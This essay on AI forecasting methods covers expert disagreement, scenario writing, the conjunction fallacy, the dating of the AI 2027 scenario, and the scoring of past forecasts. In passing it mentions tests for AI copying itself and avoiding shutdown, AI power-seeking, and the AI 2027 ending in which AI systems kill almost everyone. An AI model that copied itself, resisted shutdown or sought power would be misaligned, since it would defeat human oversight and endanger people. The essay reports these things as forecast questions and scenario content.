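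*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to look for indicators that might settle a much larger disagreement. Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Eleven others, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

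Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, but their forecasts remained far apart. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

Participants proposed questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event did or did not happen. The institute scored each question by how much its answer should change one person's forecast ("value of information") and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts ("value of discrimination").

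One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer should reduce the gap by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many widely discussed capabilities did worse. The worried group's best questions were mostly about making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

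A small example shows why the gap is so hard to close. Nora gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance and Omar gives it 1 percent. Nora thinks testers have a 60 percent chance of finding dangerous capabilities. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 26 percent if they did and lower it to 11 percent if they didn't. Omar thinks testers have a 20 percent chance of finding them, and would raise his estimate to 3 percent if they did and lower it to 0.5 percent if they didn't. The gap would grow from 19 points to 23 if the testers found the capabilities and shrink to 10.5 if they didn't. If the chance of finding them is 40 percent, halfway between the two forecasts, the expected gap is 15.5 points, down from 19.

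That reduction happens only because Nora and Omar disagree about what the testers will find. If they agreed on the chance of a finding, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, as long as Nora remained more worried than Omar. The ministry should therefore ask its experts how likely each indicator is and what they would conclude from it. If the experts agree about what will happen by 2030 and disagree only about what follows, waiting for the indicators is unlikely to narrow their disagreement.

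The institute did not ask how the questions depended on each other. Two alarming results might have the same cause, and a forecaster should then react less strongly to the second than to the first. A conditional tree deals with this by making each question depend on the answers before it. In a separate project, the institute uses AI experts' forecasts to build such a tree, choosing questions that are as informative as possible about AI risk.

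The labour ministry could build a small tree of questions to forecast whether the clerical share of employment will fall by at least 20 percent by the end of 2029. The first is whether the largest payroll supplier will automate all its processing by the end of 2027, and the panel gives this a 40 percent chance. The second, about 2028, depends on the answer to the first.

| First answer | Second question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of the 20% fall if "yes" | Chance if "no" |
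| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier automates | Do most clerks gain protection from dismissal because of AI? | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Supplier does not automate | Do most small offices run capable AI on their own computers? | 25% | 14% | 2% |

If the supplier automates, the chance of a 20 percent fall is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 30, or 22.5 percent. If it does not, the chance is 5 percent. Weighting these by 40 and 60 percent gives an overall forecast of 12 percent, which the ministry can compare with the panel's direct estimate. The calculation also shows that job protection is worth monitoring mainly if the supplier automates.

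This tree needs seven estimates, three for the questions and four for the final outcomes. A tree with five levels would need 63, most of them for events that will never happen. Experts would also have to imagine increasingly specific futures as they moved down the tree. The ministry would probably do better to stop at two levels and write the next questions once it knows what the supplier has done.

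## What is lost when many forecasts become one story

The labour ministry's team now has pooled forecasts, contrasting scenarios and a small tree of conditional forecasts, but the minister's office wants two pages on what is going to happen. Someone has to choose one path through the material and write it up as a story. Errors made at this point are hard to spot later, because each sentence in the finished text may be reasonable on its own.

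### Five likely steps can make an unlikely story

Suppose the writer picks the likeliest development at each point.

1. By the end of 2027, AI agents process invoices reliably.
2. In 2028, insurers agree to cover the agents' errors.
3. In 2029, most large employers start using the agents.
4. In 2030, small offices follow.
5. By the end of 2031, clerical employment has fallen by a fifth.

The panel gives the first step a 70 percent chance, and it gives each later step 70 percent if the steps before it have happened. The chance that all five steps happen is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent. The chance that the story goes wrong by the second step is already 51 percent.

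An official who hears this might dismiss the last step as improbable. That would also be a mistake, because clerical employment can fall by a fifth even if insurers cover nothing. If the fall has a 30 percent chance when the full story does not happen, its total chance is 16.8 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 83.2, or about 42 percent. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If five events each have a 70 percent chance on their own, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from zero to 70 percent, depending on how they are connected.

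Always choosing the most likely next step can also make a story too calm. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027, the scenario he co-wrote, should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

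### A majority for every part and a minority for the whole

A team might instead let its experts vote on each part of the story. Suppose it asks three experts about the pace of AI progress and the strength of regulation.

| Participant | Fast progress? | Weak regulation? | Both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quentin | Yes | No | No |
| Rosa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

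Two of the three participants expect fast progress and two expect weak regulation, so the writer describes a future with both. Only Petra expects that combination. If the story had a third part and each participant rejected a different part, each part would have a two-to-one majority, but nobody would expect the whole story. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The same problem arises when participants give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose each participant gives 90 percent where the table has "yes" and 10 percent where it has "no", and treats the two parts as independent. The median is 90 percent for fast progress and 90 percent for weak regulation, and multiplying these gives an 81 percent chance of both. But Petra's figure for both is 81 percent, while Quentin's and Rosa's are 9 percent each, so the median is 9 percent. The team can avoid this error by asking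 about the combination directly, as GO-Science did in 2023 when its experts voted on whole combinations of outcomes.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

A story also needs dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030. She spreads the other 43 percent over later years, with no more than 8 percent on any of them. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her cumulative probability reaches 47 percent in 2029 and 57 percent in 2030, so her median is 2030.

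A writer who wants the most likely year will set the story in 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year. If a journalist later asks the forecaster for her median and she says 2030, the journalist may report that she has pushed her forecast back by three years when she hasn't changed it.

Her median will also move as time passes. If 2027 ends without the milestone, she has to divide each later year's probability by the remaining 80 percent. The chance for 2028 becomes 15/80, or about 19 percent, and the running total reaches only 46 percent by the end of 2030. If she originally gave 8 percent to 2031, her median is now 2031, a year later than before, even though she had thought 2027 would probably pass without the milestone.

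### Why detail persuades

Each detail a writer adds to a story can only make it less likely, but people often judge the more detailed version more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this with forecasts in 1982. They asked 245 Canadian students about events in 1983, and put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. In each case, one group estimated the chance of an event and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause.

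| Who answered | Event alone | Average | Event with a cause | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Congress participants | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the two countries suspend all relations | 0.47% |
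| Congress participants | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

(The averages are geometric means.)

Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario made a suspension of relations seem more than three times as likely, though relations could have broken down for many other reasons. Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students ranked it as more likely that a suspect had killed one of his employees when the description added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police.

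These results do not prove that anyone reasoned badly, because different people saw the two versions. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a danger the others had overlooked, so their higher estimate could have been the better one. Other tests by Tversky and Kahneman rule out this explanation. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 percent of the students made it higher.

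Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its overall record did not differ from those of the other group. Some students in both experiments also had to explain why the imagined outcome had happened, but explaining it had no additional effect.

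The effect therefore varies, and imagining a football season for a few minutes is very different from studying an AI scenario for an afternoon. Still, Carroll's results are a reason to be cautious about discussing scenarios before collecting probabilities. If a workshop spends three hours on one future and ten minutes on the others, participants may give the first too high a probability. The labour ministry could give contrasting scenarios equal time, or collect estimates both before and after the discussion.

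Wording can also reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage, the share of students who made the mistake fell from 65 to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent among students who also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A team could similarly ask its experts to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many the insurers agree, then in how many the insurers agree and clerical employment falls. The experiments didn't involve AI forecasts, but the question takes little time to ask.

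### How AI 2027 got its date

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 and has been unusually open about how it was produced. In the story, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI systems then improve themselves until they reach superintelligence at the end of the year. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its systems safe, partly through luck.

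Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote the content with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the writers drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. Hundreds of people also reviewed the text, and FutureSearch, an outside group, provided independent forecasts.

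Reviewers can comment on a text without endorsing it, so this is not a pooled forecast, though readers could easily take it for one. For example, the project thanks Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that human-level AI is near. We also can't learn much about the date from the tabletop exercises, at least in the form the project now offers, because they start in April 2027 of the story, when a company has already built a superhuman coder.

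The date came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when he and Lifland began the first draft in January 2024. The story was supposed to represent his view instead of a mixture, and one of his co-authors later said that giving one person the final say had seemed better than writing by committee. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. The writers considered moving the story back a year, but decided that this would take a lot of extra time without changing its implications. The title therefore kept 2027 as Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. The launch post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the first footnote on the website explained that Kokotajlo's median was now later than 2027.

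The other writers considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it, but their medians could be much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, records the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
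| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

While they worked on the scenario, the gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 11 years to three. Lifland mostly attributes his move to earlier dates to a forecasting model and to test results, but he thinks one change, in mid-2024, came at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. This probably happens in many expert groups. The writers' agreement on a date in the late 2020s is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

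One reader objected that picking the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A co-author replied that the mode is a fair choice as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers are transparent about it. This rule is reasonable, and the invented forecaster with 20 percent on 2027 would satisfy it if she set her story at the end of that year. But disclosing the choice in a footnote is not very transparent when the title contains the date.

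Inference Magazine's 2025 review of *AI 2027* makes a related criticism of the story's intermediate steps. Lifland had estimated how long AI systems would take to acquire several abilities that the tests did not measure. His 80 percent interval ran from two weeks to 18 months for one of them, and from one month to four years for becoming cheap and fast enough. The reviewer points out that a concrete story cannot convey such a range, and thinks that the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035. The reviewer also finds that AI 2027 reads more like "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen" than a middle estimate.

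### The reported retreat

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The project replied in January that the newspapers had made three mistakes. Some implied that the writers had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's output when every input was set to its median. Some attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's inputs.

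Those mistakes can greatly exaggerate a change of mind. Someone who compares the 2027 in the title with Lifland's median of January 2035 will see a shift of about eight years. Both men's medians had moved later since publication, but by much less, about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. (These figures treat a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year, as the project does.)

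eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* shows how the terms get mixed up. It describes the writers as having predicted that autonomous AI research would "likely occur by 2027", then reports Kokotajlo's clarification that 2027 had been only "a central estimate". A reader would probably take a central estimate to be a median. Even specialists can blur the difference. Sarma and colleagues cite the project's correction, but describe Kokotajlo as shifting in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030, although his median had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice compared with the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years earlier.

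The project shares the blame for this confusion and says it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Since the articles appeared, it has made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the model's website and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. Lifland accepts that the name led more people to focus on the date than the team had expected.

### What a single story does better

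A single story still has advantages over a table of probabilities. As in staged writing, working out one path in detail can reveal that its parts don't fit together. The AI 2027 team tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find believable political conditions for such a long slowdown. That is useful to anyone whose plan depends on a long slowdown, and a probability for "slowdown" would not have revealed it. Kokotajlo uses scenarios to check policy proposals in a similar way. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, he argues that a plan has a weakness if it works only when a major government or company acts against its own incentives.

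Detail also lets critics check a forecast in ways that the bare statement that AGI may arrive in 2027 does not allow. In the story, the leading company has about 5 million chips for experiments and 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which Inference Magazine's reviewer calculates is only 25 chips per copy. If experiments are already the bottleneck in AI research, as the reviewer believes, so many extra coders would spend much of their time waiting for chips. The reviewer therefore expects them to make research between 20 percent faster and three times faster, while the scenario assumes it becomes five times as fast.

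The AI Futures Project encouraged such criticism by offering $100 for each error that readers found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal found problems in its timelines model, and the project made changes. The alternative scenarios were less successful, and Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on AI 2027. It seems much easier to get people to criticize a scenario than to write their own.

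Averaging the writers' views would have caused problems of its own. The midpoint between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians at publication was the beginning of 2030, a date for which neither had given reasons. The number of chips, the companies' revenue and the state of Chinese AI research would all have had to change to fit that date. If the team had then taken the speed of progress from one writer and the government's response from another, it could have produced a future that none of them believed in, like the one Petra, Quentin and Rosa's votes could produce.

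Giving one person the final say deals with that problem quite well. But a long chain of steps is still unlikely to come true, and the extra detail makes it less likely. For example, the writers had to specify what goals the AI systems would develop, and Lifland remembers giving their choice a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. If 2027 had a 20 percent chance and the goals had 15 percent, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 3 percent before counting any other detail. Even Kokotajlo did not expect the story to come true in every detail.

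A well-told story is also likely to seem more probable than it is. Lifland considers it an advantage that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which is close to the effect Carroll measured. This effect may have improved the forecasts of some readers who had never thought about fast AI progress, since they may have started with too low a probability. Lifland believes many people moved in the right direction. But nobody seems to have asked readers for their forecasts before and after reading, so we don't know how many overshot.

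The writers added the second ending partly to prevent this. They thought the race ending was more likely, but worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. However, the two endings split in late 2027, after AI has automated its own research. They show uncertainty about how people would respond and whether AI systems would be safe, but not about the date, which readers argued about most.

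For the labour ministry, then, a single story is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for setting its budget.

### When a story changes events

A forecast can influence the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then based its technology plans on it. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace. This was mostly helpful, since firms, investors and governments could plan around the same expectation.

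Forecasts of AI could have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic ones may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. An alarming story could also speed up development in one country and slow it in another, by persuading one government to race and another to regulate. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubts that AI will give any country a decisive military advantage, but accepts that an arms race could start merely because people think it might. A widely read scenario about such a race might contribute to that perception, though there is no good evidence that AI 2027 has done so.

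The labour ministry could have this problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it publishes a story in which most clerical jobs disappear by 2031, and applications for its courses fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a year. Employers who can't find enough clerks buy AI systems earlier than planned. Clerical employment then falls as the story described, and the ministry appears to have foreseen a change it helped cause. The story could also prevent the job losses it describes, if it leads the clerical union to win strict limits on AI. The ministry should therefore say whether its forecast assumes that people will react to it.

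### When one scenario becomes the expected future

Readers can also give a scenario a status that its writers did not. A well-known example is RCP8.5, the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate scientists adopted as common inputs for climate models. The name refers to the extra warming effect in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The pathways came without probabilities, but many studies, and much of the news coverage based on them, presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new.

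In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. They described RCP8.5 as a way to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1 percent of it, and that it was still the best match for emissions to mid-century under existing and announced policies.

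Part of the dispute is about dates, since a pathway can be close to actual emissions until 2020 or 2050 and still be a poor guide to 2100. Both sides could also agree that an extreme pathway is useful for testing whether a sea wall is high enough. The same pathway becomes a problem when someone uses it to estimate the damage a country should expect, because readers may not know that another pathway could have been used.

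AI 2027 differs from RCP8.5 because its lead writer considered its date the most likely one, but it could be misused in much the same way. A civil servant who needs a date for a planning document may take 2027 from the best-known scenario, and a colleague may then copy the date without the footnote. After two or three documents, 2027 may become the ministry's baseline without anyone having decided to adopt it.

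### What to print with the story

The writer can easily reduce most of these losses by putting a few facts next to the story. The table shows what the labour ministry might add to its two pages. The first two probabilities come from the five-step example, and the rest is invented.

| What readers need to know | What the ministry prints |
| --- | --- |
| Whose view it is | The head of the forecasting team wrote the story. Two of the five panel members expect a different course of events. |
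| Chance of all five steps | About 17 in 100 |
| Chance that clerical employment falls by a fifth by the end of 2031, by any route | About 42 in 100; individual answers range from 10 to 75 |
| When the fall is expected | Most likely year 2031, median 2033 |
| Main branch | If insurers refuse to cover AI errors in 2028, employers keep people to check the work, and the chance of the fall by 2031 drops to 25 in 100. |
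| Main dissent | One member expects no large fall before 2040, because small offices will be slow to change their software. |

The ministry should place the branch at the step its experts disagree about most, which may come early in the story. In AI 2027, that would have meant a branch in which coding systems arrive several years later. The dissenting member should write her own objection, or at least approve its wording, so that the story's author doesn't weaken it.

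Where the figures appear matters as much as whether they appear. AI 2027 had a panel of forecasts beside the text, long appendices with wide ranges, and a footnote about the date, and many readers still came away with the year in the title. A reader of the project's blog suggested putting a tracker on its front page to show how the forecasts change as evidence comes in. This would have helped in January 2026, when journalists had to search for the old medians. It would also let readers see whether the forecasters had changed their minds about the future or had only learned that a year had passed without the milestone. (By the project's own later estimate, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have moved about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story.)

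Extra figures make a two-page story harder to read, and an impatient official may skip them. The ministry could keep the table short and leave the year out of the title. It could also test the draft on three colleagues. After one reading, they would be asked how likely the writer thinks the story is, and by what year the fall in employment has an even chance of happening. If they answer "very likely" and "2031", the figures need to go nearer the top.

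## Checking the results and keeping them current

After the labour ministry publishes its forecasts, someone has to compare them with events and decide when they are out of date. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted also gave high priority to validating forecasts, including those only partly resolved.

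### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

Suppose one of the ministry's experts forecasts a 14 percent chance that the largest payroll supplier will automate all its processing by the end of 2027, and another forecasts a 60 percent chance.

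| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 0.86² = 0.74 | 0.14² = 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 |

If the supplier does automate, the second expert scores much better. The first expert then scores worse than someone who knows nothing and answers 50 percent to every question, which always gives a score of 0.25.

One event is still poor evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose each expert repeats their answer on ten similar questions. If two of the ten events happen, the first expert's score averages 0.16 and the second's 0.32. If six happen, the averages are 0.45 and 0.24.

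Forecasters can expect their best score by saying what they believe. If someone believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60 percent chance of happening expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 60 percent, but 0.40 if she reports 100 percent.

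The ministry also needs a rule for scoring revised forecasts. If an expert says 14 percent for 300 days and 90 percent for the last 65, and the event happens, her final forecast scores 0.01 but her average score over the year is 0.61. The average is fairer to colleagues who predicted the event months earlier, and more relevant to officials who had to act before the last 65 days.

### Grading a scenario

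Most scenarios, including GO-Science's, can't be given a Brier score because they have no probability and no rule for deciding whether they came true. Even if the ministry gave Augmented Growth a 45 percent chance, that forecast would be hard to score, because the world of 2030 would probably resemble Augmented Growth in some respects and Transformation Economy in others.

Karger and colleagues avoided this problem, because a panel of experts will decide which of their three scenarios is closest to reality. With more than two outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them and can reach 2. The economists' averages (38.6 percent for slow progress, 47.4 for moderate and 14 for rapid) would score 0.62 if slow progress turned out to be closest, 0.45 for moderate progress and 1.11 for rapid progress. (Some people also use this version for yes-or-no questions, which doubles the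 score, so a report should say which one it uses.)

For other scenarios, the ministry can grade the dated claims in them, such as insurers agreeing to cover AI errors in 2028. It should choose the claims before the results are in, because graders may otherwise remember the striking successes and forget the rest. A claim that AI agents "become more useful" will be correct in almost any year, so the number of correct claims means little unless readers can also see how they were worded.

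The ministry can also check whether the set of scenarios was wide enough. If clerical employment falls faster than in any of them, officials could not have used the set to test their plans against what happened. A very wide set would easily cover the outcome but would still be of little help in choosing between plans.

### The forecasts of 1964 and 1973

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published by RAND, was one of the first large Delphi studies of the future. Six panels considered science, population, automation, space, war and weapons up to 50 years ahead. Of about 150 people invited, 82 answered at least one of four questionnaires, and half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. For most events, each respondent's answers gave a year by which the event had a 50 percent chance of happening, and the study reports the median of those years.

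Nearly a decade later, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of imagined products would appear. Writing for engineers, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1974) give the expected prototype dates for nine products, taken from a Delphi with 41 experts, but don't say whether the dates are medians.

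The table compares some of these dates with later events. Gordon and Helmer charted the scientific events in order of median date, so the median date for language translators is no later than the one for reliable weather forecasts, and the one for fusion power is between 1983 and 2000.

| Study | Event | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | Automated language translators | 1975 or earlier | Free online translation became common in the 2000s and improved greatly after 2016 |
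| 1964 | Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Forecasts improved steadily, but nobody had defined "reliable" |
| 1964 | Widely accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 | Antidepressants became common in the 1990s, but may not count |
| 1964 | Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1983–2000 | No fusion plant supplies electricity in 2026 |
| 1964 | Treating some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | Trials began around 1990, and doctors reported a clear success in 2000 |
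| 1973 | Identifying people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Computers could match fingerprints by the 1980s, but matched faces in everyday photographs well only in the 2010s |
| 1973 | A machine that masters many games and learns new ones as a person would | 1980 | AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, but by playing against itself |
| 1973 | A typewriter that transcribes normal speech as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Microsoft reported this for recorded telephone calls in 2016 |

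The forecast date for gene treatment was remarkably accurate. The speech typewriter and the game player arrived more than 30 years later than forecast, even though a separate workshop had judged both feasible within 15 years.

In 1964, the war panel's median forecast was a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years and a 25 percent chance within 25 years. If "major" means a world war, neither period had one, and the forecasts' Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.06, where lower is better. A forecast of 1 percent would have scored slightly better both times, but that does not show that the risk in 1964 was 1 percent.

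### Which questions went wrong

Many of the least accurate forecasts from 1973 assumed that a machine that worked under narrow conditions would soon work under ordinary ones. Speech systems of the time could recognise 50 to 100 words spoken one at a time. Game programs already played checkers at champion level, but researchers had to write a separate program for each game. Firschein and colleagues knew that forecasters tend to overestimate near-term progress and listed unsolved problems such as using context to understand speech, but the forecast dates were still far too early.

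Other questions depended on decisions outside the laboratory. The space panel agreed closely about events it expected within 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attribute this agreement to the space programme's firm timetable. People landed on the Moon in 1969, but governments then cut their plans, and nobody has built the permanent lunar base that the panel also considered. Funding also affected machine translation. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that in 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text "in immediate prospect", and that the government cancelled its funding for such projects.

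The 1964 automation panel considered the labour ministry's question. It listed 25 developments in order of forecast date. The automation of office work and services, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force", came fifth, ahead of grammatically correct machine translation and the automated interpretation of medical symptoms. Computers can now translate grammatically, but American clerical employment kept growing throughout the 1970s. The panel's question also combined a technical change with its effect on jobs, and it was unclear whether the 25 percent referred to office staff or to all workers.

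The panel may have confused its hopes with its expectations too. It rated ten remedies for unemployment on how desirable, effective and likely they were, and the three ratings were highly correlated. New kinds of work and retraining came near the top on all three. Perhaps they deserved to, but people also tend to think that the policies they like will work and that governments will adopt them.

Vague wording caused problems even for short-range forecasts. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) obtained satisfactory answers for only 32 of 40 prediction questions. They also found that the spread of a group's answers was a better indicator of its accuracy on predictions than on almanac questions, which is another reason to keep the individual answers.

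Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes another Delphi, from 1969, whose contributors later reviewed their own forecasts and found them over-optimistic. Forecasts of human-level AI have a more mixed record. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. If human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, most of them were too optimistic, but a large minority was not. Their answers can't be given a Brier score because nobody asked them how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that respondents to surveys some four decades later still gave at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022. It also found that a well-known collection of AI predictions had apparently counted the 1972 poll twice.

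### Recent forecasts that proved too slow

A ministry that responded to this history by adding ten years to every AI forecast would have done badly in 2026. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's 80 percent time horizon. METR fits a curve to an AI model's success rate, which falls as software tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

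The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The increase from 1.5 hours was about 84 percent of what the median expert expected, with almost eight months of the year left. If the horizon doubled again by December, it would reach 6.2 hours, nearly twice the forecast.

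The forecast had not failed by 8 May, since the horizon was still below 3.4 hours, and some experts may have answered before METR published the result. But the institute looked at other benchmarks too and concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are often related, because one new model can set records on several of them in the same week, so five forecasts that are too low may be closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

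The same model's horizon at a 50 percent success rate was at least 16 hours. The gap matters to employers because someone still has to check every result from a payroll system that fails one time in five.

### AI 2027 against events

The AI 2027 team compared the scenario's dated claims with what had happened. They estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 their figure was nearer 75 percent. A year in the scenario takes about 18 months of real time at 65 percent and 16 months at 75 percent.

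The story reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. If real events kept to 75 percent of that pace throughout, they would get there at the end of 2028, and at 65 percent, in mid-2029. These dates are only rough, because the later part of the story depends on AI systems speeding up their own development. Real progress could match the early benchmark scores and then stop well short of superintelligence, or it could overtake the story if the speed-up were stronger than the writers assumed.

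A single figure for the overall pace also depends on which claims it includes. Suppose benchmark scores have moved at 90 percent of the expected pace, company revenue at 110 percent and government action at 25 percent. The average is 75 percent, but none of the three has moved at that pace. Dropping government action would raise the average to 100 percent.

The writers made these choices while grading their own work, so they had a reason to interpret doubtful cases generously. But they published the scenario before the events, and a score of 65 percent is hardly flattering. Outsiders can repeat the grading. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare the predictions of influential AI models with outcomes. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, describes an older example of outside grading, in which Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts judge 100 technology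 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had made for the year 2000. The ministry could at least ask two people from outside the team to grade each claim separately, and publish the cases where they disagree.

### A separate score for economic effects

Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't show that forecasts of rapid economic change are right, so the ministry should score benchmark forecasts and economic forecasts separately.

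We can use the invented results from earlier to answer two of the ministry's questions for the end of 2029. An AI system passes the test of 200 clerical tasks, but only 31 percent of employers use AI for a whole clerical process, so the answer to the deployment question is no.

| Forecaster | Capability | Score | Deployment | Score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researcher | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
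| Labour economist | 40% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The ministry should listen to the researcher about what AI can do and to the economist about how fast employers will adopt it, even though the economist has the better average.

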